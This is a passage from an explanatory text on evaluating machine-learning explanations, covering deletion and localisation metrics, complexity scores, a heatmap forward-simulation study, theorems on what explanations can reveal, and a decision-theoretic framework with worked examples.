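*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes a design that would make such problems easier to find. The versions for different audiences would all link to the same record of claims, test results, assumptions and disagreements. Each version would state what it had simplified, and a change in the evidence would trigger a review of every version that relied on it. XstrAI's texts also share their evidence, and the system logs its cards so that developers can inspect them, but the proposed design would let readers follow the evidence themselves.

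Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the links would take work to maintain, that privacy rules might keep readers from seeing some of the evidence, and that a shared account could crowd out other interpretations. They support the design with hypothetical cases and products that use parts of it, such as Google's NotebookLM, which can produce audio summaries for different audiences from the same documents. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) goes further and proposes software that would keep adjusting an explanation as the reader asked questions, but this is also untested.

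Links would help some readers more than others. A clinician who followed a link to the stroke model's training data could discover that half the people in it had had a stroke, and would know that this is far from normal, while a patient might see nothing wrong with the data.

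## How can one tell whether an explanation is adequate?

Readers who can't spot a flaw in the evidence need somebody else to have tested the explanation first. An explanation is adequate if it is faithful enough, and usable enough, for a stated audience and purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the possible tests into three levels, according to how close they come to real use:

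- **Functionally grounded** tests involve no people. A computer scores the explanation with a formula.
- **Human-grounded** tests give people, often without special training, a simplified task.
- **Application-grounded** tests have the intended users do their real work with the explanation, as when doctors use it to make diagnoses.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on formulas. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this when a method is still immature or an experiment would be unethical. Otherwise they think a formula works best after experiments with people have shown that it measures something useful.

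### Deletion tests

A deletion test, like the one on the LendingClub loans, replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values and checks whether the model's output changes. If it doesn't, those features were probably less important than the explanation indicated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses two such tests. Comprehensiveness is 1 if deleting the top k features changes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Sufficiency is 1 if keeping only the top k features leaves the prediction the same. The paper averages both scores over different values of k and many cases.

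The lender's scoring rule shows how this works. The average applicant scores 67. The refused applicant scored 54, having lost 6 points for the missed payment, 5 for income and 2 for debts relative to that average. An explanation with the correct ranking lists them in that order. Suppose another explanation wrongly puts debts first and the missed payment last. "Deleting" a feature here means setting it to its average, and the lender approves scores of 60 or more:

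| Ranking | Delete top 1 | Delete top 2 | Keep top 1 | Keep top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, income, debts | 60, approved | 65, approved | 61, approved | 56, refused |
| Debts, income, missed payment | 56, refused | 61, approved | 65, approved | 60, approved |

The correct ranking averages 1 for comprehensiveness and 0.5 for sufficiency, while the wrong one averages 0.5 and 0, so the test works.

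Now suppose the tester sets deleted features to zero instead. With debts set to zero, the applicant scores 60 and gets the loan, so deleting debts alone now changes the decision. The wrong ranking gets the maximum comprehensiveness score at k = 1, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Baer and colleagues report that deletion scores are sensitive to the choice of replacement value in practice too. The scores can also differ between predicted classes, and they partly reward explanations for being short or complete rather than correct.

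*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a finer measure, faithfulness correlation. The tester picks sets of features, adds up the attributions in each set, and checks how closely these totals track the change in output when those features are replaced with baseline values. The lender's attributions score perfectly if the baseline is the average, as interventional values always do for a linear model. The paper also uses "sufficiency" in a different sense, to mean whether two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction, so anyone comparing published scores has to check the formulas as well as the names.

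### Localisation tests

If testers know which part of the input matters, they can measure how well an explanation matches it. A common measure is intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a heatmap highlights 100 pixels, a tumour covers 100, and 60 belong to both, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medicine, includes this among its measures of fidelity. It holds that only studies with medical professionals can establish whether an explanation is useful.

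A more basic problem with localisation is that the tumour's position doesn't show which part of the image the model used. If a model relied on text printed on the X-ray, a faithful heatmap would highlight the text and score low, while one that wrongly highlighted the tumour would score high. Researchers try to avoid this by creating artificial data with only one useful clue, so that an accurate model presumably has to use it. Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the clue.

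### Stability and complexity

A stability check measures how much an explanation changes when the tester alters the input slightly or reruns the explanation method on the same input. It would have revealed the instability one practitioner complained of in LIME. But stability isn't enough, since a method that always returned "income matters most" would be stable and useless. Sometimes a faithful explanation should change abruptly because the model does, as the pneumonia model did at age 67.

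Complexity scores measure how hard a model or explanation should be to follow. Counting terms is the simplest way, but it ignores what the reader knows. Lalor and Guo try to include this in their cognitive complexity score:

score = sum over all operations of e^(conditions + preceding operations + 1)

Here e is about 2.718. "Conditions" are restrictions such as "only items costing more than $10", and "preceding operations" are those that feed directly into the current one. The exponent is roughly the number of things a person must hold in mind at once.

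Suppose someone wants to understand how a shop calculates its revenue. A reader with little mathematical training sees two operations. Multiplying price by quantity scores e¹, and adding up the results scores e² because the reader also has to remember the multiplication. The total is about 10.1. A reader who knows what a dot product is sees a single operation, which scores about 2.7. If the shop counts only items costing more than $10, each exponent rises by one, and the scores become 27.5 and 7.4.

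Lalor and Guo also scored two algorithms that predict how people will rate films. The first adds a film's usual deviation from the average rating to the viewer's usual deviation. The second averages the ratings of viewers with similar tastes. For readers with high-school mathematics, the first algorithm scored 172 and the second 360. For readers who know vectors and matrices, the first again scored 172 and the second 259. The second algorithm's predictions were somewhat more accurate, with a typical error of 0.79 rating points compared with 0.87.

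The score makes its assumptions about the audience explicit, which is an advantage over counting terms. But Lalor and Guo derive it from theories of memory and do not test it on readers. They concede that another curve could replace the exponential one, which would change how much worse one algorithm scores than another. They suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, which seems premature without evidence that people find an algorithm scoring 360 harder to understand than one scoring 172. The score also measures only algorithmic interpretability, so the asthma rule would have scored very well.

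*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common metrics for counterfactual explanations agreed only weakly with people's ratings of quality. Combining the metrics didn't solve the problem, and adding more of them often made predictions of people's ratings less accurate. People's ratings, however, don't measure their understanding.

### Predicting what the model will do

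Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing explanations by giving people simplified tasks. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is right. Some definitions of interpretability use the same idea. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt mentions one under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its behaviour.

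Photographs are poor material for forward simulation, because people can often recognise what is in a picture without any explanation. Baer and colleagues avoided this by giving 200 participants a task that no one could have prior knowledge of. Each participant saw wandering lines of 200 points. Every line contained a 30-point stretch with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, which made the stretch hard to find by eye.

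A simulated AI classified each line by its peak or valley and was always right. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that the AI had supposedly used, but didn't show which class the line belonged to. The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlight sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback and another 20 without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

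| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both drops were statistically significant, as was the 8.1-point drop from 85% to 70% correctness.

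The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had chosen 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as the drop they wanted to be able to rule out, and they could neither rule it out nor establish that there was any drop. Many real explanation methods may differ by about as much as 100% and 85%, so the study leaves open whether such differences matter to users.

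Between 70% and 55%, participants' accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which making an explanation worse does no further harm. That may be right, but participants at 70% were already only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy could not have dropped another 10 points unless they did worse than guessing. An easier task might show that 55% is worse than 70%.

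Participants were also more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others were close to guessing. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. So less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them. A developer who knew only that the heatmaps were fully correct would not have known that 28 people scored below 80%. Some participants described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI looked at the "hot areas", and may never have realised that they should look at the line underneath.

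People who predicted well could not always describe the right pattern. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described it correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have learned to associate a shape with a class without being able to describe the shape, since abstract lines are hard to put into words. Conversely, at 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern scored below 80%. A tester who needs people to know when a rule will stop working should therefore ask them to state the rule as well as make predictions.

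The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a 55% correct explanation is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error. A real method might highlight several irrelevant stretches instead of narrowly missing the right one.

### Earlier studies of computed scores

Baer and colleagues review three earlier studies that found no clear link between the computed scores of explanations and how well people performed with them. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores of image explanations and how well people and AI classified images together. In a forward simulation study by Colin and colleagues, people did worse on some sets of images with explanations that scored higher for correctness. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap and found that which was best depended on whether they used computed scores, people's ratings or people's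 performance.

These results are compatible with the new experiment. The earlier researchers compared existing methods, whose scores often differed only slightly and whose heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity. Participants could often recognise the objects anyway. Baer and colleagues varied only correctness, over a wide range, and found that it did make a difference. Together, the studies suggest that a very low faithfulness score is a reason to reject an explanation, but that a slightly higher score is a poor reason to prefer one explanation to another.

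### Satisfaction questionnaires

It is easy to ask people whether they found an explanation clear and complete. Baer and colleagues did so with five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a popular questionnaire that nobody has properly validated. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although average accuracy was barely above chance.

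Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43). Even then, the correlation came mainly from people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. These subgroups were small, but the pattern is discouraging because testers most need a warning when people have not understood. Questionnaires can still show whether people dislike an explanation or would refuse to use it.

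### Learning about the model but not the task

The simulated AI in the line experiment never made mistakes, so anyone who learned how it classified lines also learned the correct way to classify them. Real models make mistakes, and a person can become good at predicting a model without getting any better at the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, explain formally why this happens. (This Chen is not the author of the Shapley value study.)

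A review of 32 papers that tested people's understanding found that every test concerned at least one of three things: the true answer f(X) for a case X, the model's answer g(X), and whether the two differ, which the review calls model error. A doctor mostly needs the true answer, while someone refused a loan may care more about the model's answer and whether it was wrong.

Chen, Feng and colleagues then prove two theorems about an explanation calculated only from the model:

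1. If people can't see the model's answer, the explanation can help them predict it.
2. If people can see the model's answer, the explanation can't help them judge the true answer or spot the model's errors any better than the answer alone does, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

In the second theorem, everything in the explanation comes from the model and the case, so the explanation adds no new evidence about the truth. The proof also assumes that the model's answer is already the best it can give. Someone who knows nothing about the task has nothing to compare the explanation with, so their best policy is to accept the model's answer, whatever the explanation contains.

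Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" as the reason the model chose "sports". The alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with that category, and use that to predict the model's next answer. But it can't tell whether the link makes sense, so it can't tell when the model is wrong.

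A person can judge an explanation against what they already know about the subject. Someone who knows that race should not affect a parole decision can be suspicious of a prediction that relied on it, and someone who knows education usually makes reoffending less likely can question a prediction that counted it as raising the risk.

Explanations can also teach people something new, though this takes some effort. In one dataset, paid writers had invented the fake reviews, all of hotels in Chicago. One model for this dataset treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. This seems absurd, but people who make up a visit tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out learns something about fake reviews, but only by using what they know about people.

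The theorem doesn't cover cases where the model displays only the word "fake" and not how sure it is. The model might have been 51% or 99% sure, and an explanation that hinted at this could help people guess when it is wrong, if they also knew that its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that include outside evidence. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding such evidence, for instance by telling users how often the model is right when it relies on the word "Chicago".

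In one experiment, 242 people guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction from a made-up model, and the feature that had supposedly mattered most. For some, the features were called only "A" and "B". These participants agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

Among the people who saw the names, 70 believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When the model's prediction matched what these people would expect, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. Since the predictions were identical, the explanation caused the difference. Whether the prediction was expected had a much larger effect, as people accepted unexpected predictions only about a quarter of the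 time.

The experiment measured agreement, not correct answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly test the theorems. But people agreed with the model most when they knew least, which suggests that agreement is not a reliable sign of understanding.

### Decision quality

Application-grounded tests measure whether explanations help people do their work better. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of software that offers homework hints, which researchers can evaluate by students' later test results. They also recommend comparing a computed explanation with one written by a person, since it is easy to do better than no explanation.

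*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 results on people making decisions with AI, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve their decisions. An average like this is hard to interpret. An explanation might fail to improve a decision because it is bad, because people ignore it, or because they would have decided correctly without it.

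Guo and colleagues use decision theory to separate these possibilities. The tester first specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available and the value of each outcome. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. The result is worth 1 if the patient turns out to have the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy is worth 0.5 either way. The best policy is then to order a biopsy if the chance of disease is above 50%. With those values settled, the tester estimates three quantities:

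- **Theoretic value** is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about each case than with only the overall frequency of the disease. It depends on the decision and not on the explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation is likely to help.
- **Human-complementary value** is how much of the useful information is missing from the decisions people already make.
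- **Behavioural value** is how much people's decisions actually improve when the tester gives the explanation to some of them at random.

The theoretic value for the biopsy decision, estimated from chest X-ray records, was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could score without looking at any patient's data. So there was room for an explanation to help.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. As in the theorem about human knowledge, the explanation is calculated from the case and the model's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both could work out everything in it. Anyone who expects explanations to be useful is therefore assuming that people sometimes misread the information they have, or draw the right conclusion from it and still choose badly. A good explanation makes the relevant information easier to use.

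Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They did this badly without explanations, which left plenty of room for improvement. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples raised it by 8, but heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, much of the benefit may have been unrelated to the explanations' content.

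In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about one point, and some lowered it slightly. People can already tell whether a review is positive, and most of the explanations gave them almost no useful information beyond their own judgements. Guo and colleagues suggest running a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss. Here, a pilot could have saved the researchers from testing explanations that had little chance of helping.

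### A worked example

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. It does much better on some cases than on others. In 60% of cases it is right 95% of the time, and in the remaining 40% it is right only 57.5% of the time:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.57 + 0.23 = 0.80

An explanation reveals which group each case belongs to, for example whether the model relied on a clear X-ray or a blurred one. The user knows how accurate the model is in each group, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

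Consider a user who is right 75% of the time in both groups. Without the explanation, this user should always follow the model, because 80% is better than 75%. With it, the user can follow the model on the easy cases and rely on their own judgement for the hard ones:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87

The explanation can raise this user's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. Another user is right only 55% of the time in both groups of cases. The model is more accurate than that even on the hard cases, so the second user should always follow it, and the explanation cannot improve their accuracy. If the explanation persuaded them to trust their own judgement on the hard cases, their accuracy would fall to 79%.

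The benefit depends on whether the user is right more than 57.5% of the time on the hard cases, which their overall accuracy doesn't show. Someone who is right 95% of the time on the easy cases and 45% on the hard ones also averages 75%, but would gain nothing because they struggle with the same cases as the model.

The same arithmetic can show how faithful an explanation has to be. Suppose it names the wrong group in a share w of cases, equally often in both groups. The user who is right 75% of the time then ignores the model on some easy cases, losing 20 points of accuracy there, and follows it on some hard ones, losing 17.5:

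accuracy = 0.87 − w × (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.175) = 0.87 − 0.19w

If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, this user still reaches 85.1%. If it is wrong more than about 37% of the time, the user does better by ignoring it. For the user who is right 55% of the time, even a perfectly faithful explanation has no value for this decision. So no single faithfulness score can be high enough for everybody.

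The explanation could add at most seven points, and real users may gain less. If a trial found that they reached 83%, the explanation would have added three of the seven points, and training might recover some of the rest. If they reached 87%, a clearer explanation of the same facts could add nothing more.

In this example, a label saying "the model is often wrong on cases like this" would provide the same benefit without explaining anything. Afroogh and colleagues argue that experts should verify the predictions of black boxes against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of explaining them after the fact. That may well be enough for a user who only has to decide when to rely on a model. It would not help an applicant who wants to know what to change, or a researcher looking for a fault that nobody has thought to test for. Still, a fair trial should compare an explanation with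 a simple reliability label as well as with nothing.

Testing an explanation with decision theory requires knowing the right answer in each case, which records can obscure. A doctor who treated asthmatics as low-risk would have appeared to make good decisions according to the pneumonia records, because most of those patients survived with intensive care. Some purposes, such as letting people contest a decision, are also hard to value. The tester can count the wrongful refusals that people overturn, but somebody still has to decide how much a successful appeal is worth.

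### A short procedure

These tests are most useful in a fixed order, with the cheap ones first. The hospital ward that scores patients' risk of falling could proceed as follows:

1. **Name the audience, the question and the decision.** For example, a night nurse wants to know why the score flagged a patient, and has to decide whether to move the patient closer to the nurses' station. Mittelstadt stresses that the choice of method should match the needs of the people involved and the local setting. The ward should also write down what each kind of mistake would cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that some systems need no explanation, because errors have no serious consequences or because people have already tested the system thoroughly in real use.
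2. **Check faithfulness.** If the explanation names the main reasons for a flag, the tester can delete those features and see whether the flag disappears, using more than one neutral value. If it says that stopping sedatives would remove the flag, the tester can make that change and recalculate the score. The check should include unusual patients, such as those who can't stand. The decision determines how much error is tolerable.
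3. **Test understanding.** The tester hides the score and asks nurses to predict whether new patients will be flagged. The nurses should also describe the rule in their own words and answer at least one question that the explanation can't settle, such as whether stopping the sedatives would prevent a fall. A comparison group does the same without the explanation.
4. **Test use.** A pilot without explanations shows which patients nurses misjudge. The ward then gives some shifts the explanation, others a simple reliability label and others only the score, choosing at random. It should compare the number of falls and injuries between these groups, not check whether each flagged patient fell. A nurse who prevents a fall makes a correct flag look like a mistake.

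If the explanation fails the faithfulness check, the ward needs a different explanation, however much the nurses like it. If nurses misunderstand a faithful explanation, the ward can rewrite it or train the nurses. If they understand it but make no better decisions, rewriting it probably won't help. They may already know the information in it, or the ward may have too few beds near the nurses' station for them to act on it.
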